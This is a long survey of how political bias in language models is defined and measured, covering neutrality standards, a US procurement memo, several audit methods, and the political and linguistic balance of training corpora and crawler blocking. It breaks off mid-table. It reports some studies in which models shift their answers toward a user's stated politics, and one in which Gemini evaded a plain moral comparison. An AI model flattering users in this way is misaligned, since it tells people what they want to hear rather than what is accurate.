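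The standards conflict on global warming. Giving each view equal space is misleading, and matching public opinion gives a wrong answer 30% of the time. Only due weight leads directly to a plain yes. Maximum equal approval might also allow one, if doubters accept that an answer can describe their view fairly and still reject it. If they don't, seeking equal approval will favour vaguer answers. Stray calls maximum equal approval a default "in the absence of more specific knowledge", so strong evidence could override it.

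Treating mirrored requests equally is not enough to show that a model is impartial. It could write equally persuasive essays on both sides for a debating club and still answer "yes" when someone asks whether one side's claim is true.

Developers therefore tend to combine standards. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists among the company's aims for its assistant factual accuracy on every topic, and several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Somebody still has to decide which questions have a consensus. In Hall's example of a model getting this wrong, someone asked Google's Gemini in February 2024 whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it left the answer to the individual.

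### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no standard can deliver complete neutrality. They argue that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some political views reject, that the middle of the political spectrum is also a position, and that staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. They also say no one can fully check for neutrality, because an answer's effects are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Technical obstacles include slanted data and the randomness of output. A model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a one-sided answer.

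"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" concludes that developers should try to approximate neutrality, and describes eight ways to do so. A model can refuse a question, avoid it by giving related information, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label the answer as slanted. A developer can make a model treat every user alike, make it reflect each user's own views, or publish its leanings. Across the market, users can choose among models with different slants.

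Each approximation has a drawback. Refusal leaves people without information they may need, such as what their rights are. Avoidance can still be slanted, since a model that is asked how much to spend on schools and replies with the current figure may seem to endorse it. Presenting all reasonable views requires someone to decide what is reasonable. Two of the eight also conflict, because a model cannot both treat every user alike and reflect each user's views.

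Fisher and colleagues themselves discuss some replies. One is that a narrower neutrality may be possible, in which principles are justified without assuming that one way of life is best, provided people accept that this too rests on values such as tolerance. Another is that even approximate neutrality may be undesirable, since some people want a model with opinions and companies have a right to free speech.

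The argument is also stronger against some standards of impartiality than others. If silence helps the stronger side, a model cannot be neutral in its effects, but it can still give equally good help with mirrored requests. Randomness is a problem for any single answer, but testers can average over many answers.

A different reply is that neutrality is the wrong target. In Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a research proposal on a funding website, David Rozado and Philip Tetlock separate a model's preference for certain views (VP) from its "epistemic integrity" (EI), which covers accurate recall, fair weighing of evidence and good forecasting. They then define ideological bias as

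IB = VP × (1 − EI)

When EI is at its maximum of 1, the bias score is zero however strongly the model favours one side. This makes sense for global warming, where a model that follows the evidence should favour one answer. It works badly for the death penalty, because a model with perfect recall and excellent forecasts could call for abolition in every conversation and still score zero.

### The US procurement rule

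The US government requires the language models it buys to be neutral and truthful. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. That December the White House budget office told agencies how to apply it in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, unless the user prompted those judgements or can readily see them.

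The memorandum has no general rule for cases where the two principles conflict. A footnote suggests that agencies can weigh them differently depending on how a tool is used, because truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

The ban on encoded judgements covers only intentional ones. If a developer trains a model on ordinary web text and it turns out to argue better for one party than for the other, the ban would not apply, because nobody encoded that slant on purpose. An agency could still object that the model is not a neutral tool, or that the slant has caused factual errors. But the memorandum has no clause on unintended skew in training data, which is the kind developers are most likely to overlook.

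Agencies can still look for such a skew. They must request a summary document about the model, the system or the data. According to the memorandum, vendors seldom produce all three, so an agency may not receive a summary of the data. Agencies can also ask about pretraining and post-training, and request the results of bias tests such as paired prompts. Those tests can detect a slant whatever its cause, but the memorandum does not set a passing score.

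Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to put the principles into their purchasing procedures, along with a way for staff to report violations. Contracts should let an agency terminate if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

### Questionnaires

In the oldest common test, a model takes a political quiz and must choose from fixed answers. The best-known quiz, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave it to six models from five developers. They scored strong agreement as 2, agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and strong disagreement as −2, and reversed the sign for left-wing statements, so the average runs from −2 on the left to 2 on the right. All six models scored on the left, between −1.23 and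 −0.42.

By the researchers' count, 36 of the test's 62 statements express right-wing views and only 20 express left-wing ones. A model that mildly agreed with everything would score (36 − 20)/62, or 0.26 to the right of centre. Models tend to agree with statements, so this imbalance probably makes them look less left-wing than they otherwise would.

Törnberg and Schimmel also compared the models with the public, using 1,540 questions from Pew surveys. They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each model's answers were from those of Democrats and Republicans. For ordered answers, this distance is the sum of the gaps between cumulative percentages, which the researchers divided by its largest possible value. Depending on the model, the answers were closer to those of Democrats on 57% to 63% of all the questions and on 75% to 82% of the 293 most partisan ones.

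Suppose 70% of Democrats want more spending on a programme, 20% want the same and 10% want less, while 20% of Republicans want more, 30% want the same and 50% want less. A model that always answers "more" is at a distance of 0.20 from Democrats and 0.65 from Republicans. A model that always answers "the same" is at a distance of 0.40 from Democrats and 0.35 from Republicans, so it counts as closer to Republicans even though it always chose the middle option.

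Questionnaires are easy to repeat, and they can reveal a preference that balanced prose would hide. Such a preference matters if a model has to make choices on someone's behalf. But people seldom ask a chatbot to answer multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the left-wing option when it must choose may still explain both sides well when it can answer at length.

### Ratings by users of both parties

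Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked models about contested topics, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, and had a representative sample of Americans rate the answers. The respondents said whether each answer was slanted and in which direction, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each model.

In the late summer 2025 run that Hall describes, the raters saw a noticeable left-wing slant in every major model except Gemini, and the most in Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers highest for quality when raters considered them unslanted. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that prompts can move many models to a more neutral stance that more users trust.

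This method comes closest to Stray's standard, although asking raters whether an answer is slanted differs from asking whether it fairly includes their view. It measures perception, which is what matters for trust, but not accuracy. Raters who dislike a fact may call a correct statement of it slanted. Raters also cannot notice an omission unless they already know what is missing.

### Paired prompts

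Anthropic tests whether a model treats requests from opposing political sides equally. Its researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and the two prompts in each pair approach the same topic from opposite sides. The tasks included essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers. A pair counts as even-handed if both answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader separately recorded refusals and whether answers acknowledged opposing views.

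In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. However, the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

Grok did well on paired prompts but looked the most left-wing to the American raters. Both results can be right, because a model may help liberals and conservatives equally well when they ask for an argument and still lean left when someone asks an open question. Paired prompts show whether a model favours one side's requests, but they can miss a slant in its answers to open questions.

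Hall objects to companies grading themselves because a biased model may not detect its own bias and because the public has little reason to trust the result. Anthropic partly addressed this by using other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements, while people agreed with each other on 85% in a similar exercise. But models can agree because they make the same mistakes, and Hall reports that their ratings of slant often differ from Americans' ratings. Models can also apply the same rule differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

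Anthropic's latest even-handedness scores, published on October 14, 2026, are 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, found no number of prompt pairs, grader or margin of error published with the scores. The site ran its own test with 36 different pairs and a judge from another company, which passed Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on 34 to 36 of them. A test this small cannot confirm a rate of 99%, because a model that failed on 8% of pairs would still pass all 36 about one time in twenty.

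Equal treatment is also a poor goal when the evidence is unequal. On global warming, an honest model will give much stronger evidence for one side, and a grader looking for similarly strong evidence for both could penalise it. Rozado and Tetlock's "turnabout tests" avoid this problem by keeping the evidence the same and changing only the political cues. For example, a model might assess the same mathematical proof twice, once attributed to a left-wing author and once to a right-wing one.

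In 2026 Rozado reported results for thirty models. The models modestly favoured the left when only a person's politics changed, and more capable models did so less. They favoured the left more strongly when the evidence itself had a political setting, such as data on whether a policy worked, and here more capable models were no less biased. Instructing the models to ignore political cues reduced the effect but did not remove it. The method tests whether a model weighs evidence consistently, so it is of little help with disputes purely about values.

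### OpenAI's test of charged questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) looks for bias in individual answers. OpenAI's researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions: neutral, mild liberal, heated liberal, mild conservative and heated conservative. One heated conservative question describes the country as "being invaded" and asks why the military isn't securing the border.

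A GPT-5 model then graded each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was slight on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate on heated ones. Heated liberal questions reduced objectivity more than heated conservative ones did.

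The test distinguishes five faults, so a developer can use it to see what to fix. But OpenAI wrote the questions, the definition of objectivity and the grading instructions, and used its own model to do the grading. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging any one of them.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes responses that have nothing to do with politics, such as recipes and code. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

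### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post reported that leading chatbots mostly gave left-wing arguments when its reporters asked them political questions. The reporters recorded whether each answer contained left-wing arguments, right-wing arguments or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-wing arguments in 80% of its answers and both kinds in 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-wing arguments in 43.3% of its answers.

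The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, which leaves little room for a second side. A critic repeated the test under those limits and got similar results, then relaxed the limits step by step.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-wing arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-wing arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
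| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last step kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-wing answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-wing one. This removed, for example, a question on whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Post treated "yes" as the right-wing answer, but most Republicans would reject it.

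The criticism makes the Post's finding much smaller but doesn't eliminate it. An answer can mention both sides and still favour one, and on a stricter measure, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers in the last set leaned at least slightly left, as did 29.5% of Claude's. Two other models scored these answers, and the set had only 95 per tested model. The Post's figures are best read as evidence of what these models leave out when limited to 30 words. That could matter for brief summaries, but the figures are weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

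### Swedish writing tasks

Most of these tests use American politics, which has two main parties. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, in a team led from Chalmers University of Technology, tested six models on the politics of Sweden, which has eight parties in parliament, before its September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and used a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each combination. This made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each generated text on a five-point scale from wholly for the proposal to wholly against it, with refusals counted separately.

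On the neutral versions, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts for 77 of the 107 proposals. On 50 of the proposals, Grok wrote texts wholly in favour for most tasks. Grok also stood out on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 to 2, it scored 1.22 for requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged −0.03. American raters had called Grok the most left-wing model a year earlier, but the version, country and task were different.

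The researchers then measured the distance between each model's scores and the parties' positions. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, though Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The university announced the results under the title *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026).

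The distances are hard to interpret because the parties' positions could be −2, −1, 1 or 2, but never 0. A perfectly balanced model, scoring 0 on every proposal, would be 1 point from a party with a mild view and 2 points from one with a strong view. It would therefore look closest to whichever party gave the mildest answers, even though it had no political leaning.

Some of the supposedly neutral prompts were also one-sided. For example, one was a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". This may help explain why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal. The planned check of the classifier by human coders was also unfinished. The study is stronger evidence of how models differ from one another, since they all received the same prompts.

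### Who the model thinks is asking

Bruinsma and colleagues sent each prompt alone, without the conversation history a regular user builds up. That history can affect the answers, because models adapt to what they can infer about a user. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this by adding one sentence before the survey questions, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

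On the 500 most partisan Pew questions, the models had been closer to Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. That share fell to 14% to 43% when the asker was a conservative Republican, and rose only to 85% to 93% when the asker was a progressive Democrat. The shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left, measured by the change in Wasserstein distance.

The researchers think the models already assume a left-leaning asker. They asked the models to pick the answer the asker wanted to hear on 30 of the most partisan questions. The models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when they had no information about the asker, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies, often because of the multiple-choice format.

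A simpler explanation for part of the effect may be that models read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80, whereas models committed to their views should have resisted. This evidence is weak because it comes from six models and the starting score is used to calculate both quantities being compared, which tends to produce a correlation by itself.

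The guess about the asker doesn't explain all of the left-wing lean either. The researchers also described the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing civics homework. On the 30 questions, the answers given to the student were almost the same as those given with no description. The other two descriptions moved the answers right by about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. Most users who don't mention their politics would probably get answers close to those the audits measured.

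A conservative who mentions their views may get very different answers from one who does not. Whether that is a fault depends on the standard. Changing answers this way brings a model closer to reflecting each user's views, which is one of Fisher and colleagues' eight approximations of political neutrality, but it violates another, treating every user alike. A single audit score cannot show how answers vary between users, so Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that auditors vary the asker's identity and report how much the answers change.

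## Which texts are collected

Audits have found that many models lean left when they answer American political questions, but these audits cannot show where the lean comes from. One possible source is the text that developers collect. Researchers found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the open corpora they examined, although the size of the imbalance is uncertain.

### Where the text comes from

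Web crawls supply most of the text because the other sources are small. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) gives the sizes of several widely used corpora. RefinedWeb has about 600 billion tokens and C4 has 156 billion, both taken from Common Crawl. Wikipedia has 4.3 billion, and BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, has 1.28 billion. If a developer combined all four without repeating any, more than 99% of the mix would be web crawl. Some corpora, including Dolma, also contain forum posts and social media.

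Many corpora start from Common Crawl, so they share its gaps. Its crawler obeys site owners' rules and avoids overloading their servers. As a result, highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented, according to a note with its statistics on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Small technical settings also affect which texts are collected. In its notes to one earlier crawl, Common Crawl says its software asked websites for English content, so a site with several language versions would tend to send the English one.

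Filtering then changes the balance of texts again. C4 ended up heavily skewed towards Wikipedia articles, patents and US news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

### Languages

*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English accounted for 40.6% of the pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 release. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, which counts websites rather than pages, put English at 49.5% in August 2026. The next table uses figures from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), which compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers.

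| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

German has about 21 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. Developers often widen the gap when they choose what to keep. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the mix of languages in several models' training data by having the models generate random text and identifying its languages. The estimated share of English was much higher than in Common Crawl. This method assumes that a model's random output resembles its training data.

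Training corpora contain hardly any text in some languages. The multilingual version of C4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese. When a language has so little text, a handful of publishers can supply much of a model's training text in that language. For example, state media outlets account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the web corpus FineWeb-2, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

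### Which sites block crawlers

Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. The best-known crawlers are Common Crawl's CCBot, OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Crawlers can ignore the file, though earlier research found that the major AI crawlers that promise to obey it generally do.

Reliable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reliable with 710 that it rates as sources of misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reliable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reliable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

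By May 2025, about 48% of the reliable sites and 3% of the misinformation sites barred CCBot. Out of 100 sites of each kind, about 52 reliable ones and 97 misinformation ones would therefore still be open to Common Crawl. The effect on an actual corpus is probably smaller. A site that started blocking in 2024 can still appear in older releases of Common Crawl, which developers such as the Olmo 3 team also use. Some servers also refuse crawlers that their robots.txt doesn't mention. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under ClaudeBot's name, 24.8% of reliable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to refuse them.

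The largest news sites block AI crawlers more often than smaller publishers do. The marketing company BuzzStream checked 100 top news sites in the US and UK and found that 79% blocked at least one crawler that collects training data, Search Engine Journal reports. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a running count of about 500 publishers by the news industry standards body IPTC, shows that 41.3% block CCBot and 50.9% block none of the 63 crawlers it tracks.

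Blocking could also change the political balance of news text. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* names the seven sites in a top 50 that allowed all eleven crawlers in the analysis: Fox News, GB News, the Drudge Report, The Independent, the Standard, Politico and Substack. Several of these lean right, but seven sites are too few to establish a pattern. Publishers can also make deals with AI companies. Axel Springer, for example, allowed OpenAI to answer users' questions with news from its websites, according to the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?*

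Outside the news industry, few websites opt out of AI training, and often the owner did not make the choice. Lawenda (2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*) checked 3.4 million websites with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains in October 2026. The share opting out ranged from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech ones. Popular sites were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as the rest. One company's default setting for online shops produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Where owners had to switch on the opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% did.

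This default probably has little effect on slant, because online shops contain little political argument, but it could noticeably reduce the amount of Czech text available for training. Lawenda also found that studies using Common Crawl's own lists of sites miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs, because sites that block its crawler rarely appear on those lists.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

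Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political balance of six datasets used to train three open models. They took random samples of about 200,000 to 300,000 documents from five of the datasets and used all the English documents in the sixth. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covered non-political text and political text with no evident leaning.

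| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 6,089 | 2,676 | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 7,807 | 3,060 | 2.6 |
| Dolma | Pretraining, OLMo 2 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | Late pretraining, OLMo 2 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
| DPO-Mix | Preference training, OLMo 2 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |
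| SFT-Mix | Fine-tuning, OLMo 2 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |

In every dataset, at least 93% of the documents were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 2.3 to about 12.

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also came from different sources. Blogs were the largest source of political text overall, but mattered more on the right. In Dolmino, blogs among the 25 biggest sources supplied 21% of right-leaning documents and 7% of left-leaning ones, while established news outlets supplied 1% of right-leaning documents and 14% of left-leaning ones. The Guardian and HuffPost were the main sources of left-leaning text. In Dolma, online communities and sites such as FreeRepublic and Townhall were more prominent sources of right-leaning text than National Review or The Telegraph. Dolmino's right-leaning sources included Conservapedia and the Institute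 for Creation Research, both fundamentalist Christian sites.

Even if the counts were equal, a model trained on one side's case mainly from edited newspapers and the other's mainly from blog posts may learn a better-sourced version of the first side's case.

### How reliable the counts are

Ceron and colleagues tested the labelling model on 4,434 US news articles that people had already labelled, and its labels matched theirs for 75% of the articles. It mislabelled 14.1% of the neutral articles as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. In the four pretraining corpora, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning labels ranges from 2.3 to 3.1. The model might have produced similar ratios from a corpus with no political documents.

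The 14.1% error rate from news articles cannot apply to the whole corpus, because the model labelled only 4.3% of Dolma's documents left-leaning, correctly or not. Most of the neutral web documents are unrelated to politics, so they are probably easier to classify than news.

Errors might still split 2.6 to 1 between left and right labels in Dolma, but that would not explain the imbalance. If half of the documents labelled left or right were really neutral, removing them at that ratio would leave about 6,500 left-leaning and 2,200 right-leaning documents, a ratio of about 3 to 1. Errors with this split could create the whole imbalance only if nearly all the political labels were wrong.

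A test on news articles also cannot rule out that the errors are more lopsided on web pages. If half the labels were wrong and the errors split 5 to 1, the ratio among the remaining documents would fall to 1.7. The model also mislabelled 5.6% of right-leaning articles as left-leaning and made the opposite mistake only 1.4% of the time, which would slightly inflate the left-leaning total.

The 12-to-1 ratio in the fine-tuning data is especially sensitive to labelling errors. If the model mislabelled one in a hundred neutral documents as left-leaning, those errors would make up about two thirds of all the documents it labelled left-leaning.

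The researchers also ran a check without the labelling model, counting documents from well-known US news outlets whose articles people had rated for political leaning. Dolma had 2,624 documents from left-leaning outlets and 486 from right-leaning ones. Most outlets on the list lean left, so the researchers weighted the counts to correct for this. The left-leaning share was then 59% in Dolma, 62% in RefinedWeb and 65% in Dolmino, which gives left-to-right ratios between 1.5 and 1.9.

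By the weighted figures, a typical left-leaning outlet on the list supplied more documents than a typical right-leaning one. A model trains on the unweighted documents, so the raw ratio of more than five to one is closer to the mix of these outlets in its training data. Both figures include unslanted articles, such as a left-leaning newspaper's football results, so neither is a count of slanted articles. The list also leaves out the blogs that supply much of the right-leaning text.

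Together, the two checks make it likely that these pretraining corpora contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, but they do not establish a ratio of two or three to one.

### Whether the text explains the answers

Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the documents with the positions that models take. They used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, covering eight policy issues such as migration and the welfare state. Each model responded to 72 versions of each statement, 30 times per version. If a model agreed A times and disagreed D times, its stance on the statement was

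(A − D) / (A + D)

This runs from −1 for constant disagreement to 1 for constant agreement. The researchers combined the results for each issue, giving more weight to consistent answers. They scored the left- and right-leaning documents similarly, by counting how many supported and opposed each policy. In Dolma, for example, 32% supported a larger welfare state and 4% opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.78.

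The correlation between the documents' stances and the models' stances averaged 0.87, ranging from 0.63 for Pythia to 0.93 for two later versions of OLMo 2. The base models already leaned in much the same directions as the later versions, which is relevant to the dispute over which stage of training matters most.

These correlations are imprecise because they cover only eight policy issues. The correlation between the OLMo 2 base model and Dolma is 0.88, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, the interval includes zero.

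The correlations also cannot link a model's stances to its own training data in particular. The stances in the pretraining corpora correlated with one another at 0.97 to 0.99, so a model trained on one corpus would match the others almost equally well. The labelling may also have made documents and models look more alike than they are. Another Llama model labelled the documents' stances, with an average macro F1 of 0.65. If it tended to label ambiguous documents with the stances it expresses itself, and other models express the same stances, the correlation would rise.

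In one exception, the pretraining documents opposed an "open foreign policy" on balance, while the models supported it. This shows how much the comparison depends on the questions, since the statements given to the models were mostly about the European Union, while the documents discussed subjects such as the Middle East and the war in Ukraine.

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) found a similar but weaker relationship on American issues. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases on topics such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. For each case, they searched five corpora for keywords such as "lethal injection" and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision. They then asked eight models about the same cases.

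The political views of two versions of OLMo had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with those in Dolma, their training corpus. Both versions matched Dolma significantly better than they matched Americans surveyed on the same questions. A corpus can therefore give a model political views that differ from the public's. Because these correlations are based on 32 cases, one unusual topic would affect them less than it would affect correlations based on eight issues.

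But GPT-4o's views also correlated significantly with those in Dolma, although OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. A match with a corpus is therefore weak evidence that a model learned its views from it. The views of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with those in the English corpora, and the researchers suspect that they partly reflect text in other languages.

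Neither study shows cause, because the researchers did not change the training data. Feng, Park and colleagues did change it in an early experiment, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), by training existing models further on partisan news and social media. They then tested the models' political leanings, which generally moved towards the slant of the added text, though usually not far. This is better evidence of cause, but as Xu and colleagues point out, such experiments add a second stage of training and seldom show what happens in the first. Repeating pretraining with different political mixes would cost much more.

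### How frequency affects factual answers

The amount of text about a subject also affects how well models answer factual questions about it. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) tested pairs of sentences that mean the same thing. Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, gives the example of the footballer Diego Maradona and his brother Raúl in *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025). If Diego has a sibling named Raúl, then Raúl has a sibling named Diego, but a model may accept one sentence more readily than the other.

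The researchers turned thousands of such relationships into sentences and counted how often each name appeared in Dolma. OLMo models were more likely to accept a sentence that began with a common name and ended with a rare one. This preference largely disappeared when both names were common. Llama and Qwen models had the same weakness, although their training data is not public.

The same thing could happen in politics. A model might confirm that a large party formed a coalition with a small one, but be less likely to confirm it when the sentence names the small party first. Neither answer would express an opinion, yet the model would be less reliable about the party that people write about less.

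Frequency also influences which people and things a model treats as popular. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 entities in OLMo's training data, 400 of each of five types. Half were the most frequently mentioned of their type and half the least. The researchers had models judge which of two entities was more popular, and concluded that exposure during pretraining explains these judgements. A user who asks for the world's best-known economists may therefore get the ones mentioned most often in mainly English text.

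Recent models still tend to produce more information about prominent subjects than obscure ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided subjects into three groups by how much information Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, holds about them. GPT-5.4's recall, the share of the reference information it produced, rose from 24% for the least prominent group to 39% for the most prominent. Its accuracy rose much less, from 76% to 79%. For obscure subjects, the main problem was omission rather than error. DeepSeek V3.2 showed a similar rise in recall, but Llama 4 Scout produced little information about any group.

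### What outsiders can find out about closed models

Outsiders cannot repeat these counts for most commercial models. Xu and colleagues note that many companies disclose very little about their training data, not even its size or sources.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the European Commission's 2025 template, providers name their main datasets and, for text they scraped themselves, the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer domains. The list could show readers whether a developer scraped a particular newspaper heavily, but not how many of its articles remained after filtering, how often the developer repeated them in training, or what positions they took.

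Developers can describe a dataset's sources, filtering and known biases in an accompanying datasheet, also called a data card. Xu and colleagues recommend datasheets for training corpora, along with laws requiring independent audits. An audit could find a slant that the developer does not know about or chooses not to mention.

For open corpora, anyone can check such descriptions with search tools. WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?") finds documents that contain chosen words, and Xu and colleagues used it for the Supreme Court cases. *Infini-News* (2026) lets users search 1.36 billion news articles from Common Crawl, covering August 2016 to April 2026. Hugging Face hosts an index of the April 2026 crawl, which users can search by domain or language without downloading the crawl's 2.19 billion pages.

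These tools show outsiders what text was publicly available, but give only indirect evidence of what a closed model was trained on. The developer may have filtered out a newspaper that appears in Common Crawl, or may have collected a missing one separately or bought a licence to it.

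## How quality filters choose among texts

Developers discard most of the text that Common Crawl collects, using quality filters to select readable, informative pages. The filters have no rule about who wrote a page or which side it takes, but they remove some groups' writing far more often than others'.

### The steps from crawl to corpus

Developers usually start by filtering pages by language. A small classifier estimates how likely a page is to be in English, for example, and the developer discards pages that score below a cutoff. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) list cutoffs from 0.5 for Meta's LLaMA to 0.99 for C4. They also tested four language detectors on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to reject pages from East Asian sites as from northern European ones, although another had already classed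 all the pages as probably English. Some low-scoring pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained many product names or foreign place names.

The next filters apply fixed rules. C4 excludes lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages containing a blocklisted word. Other common rules limit repetition or require ordinary words such as "the" and "with".

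Developers also remove duplicates. A common method, MinHash, reduces each page to a short fingerprint based on its word sequences, and pages with very similar fingerprints count as copies. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes using it for an Arabic model. The last step is often a quality classifier trained to distinguish a small set of admired texts from ordinary web pages.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much of a random sample of Common Crawl passes widely used filters.

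| Filter | Text left |
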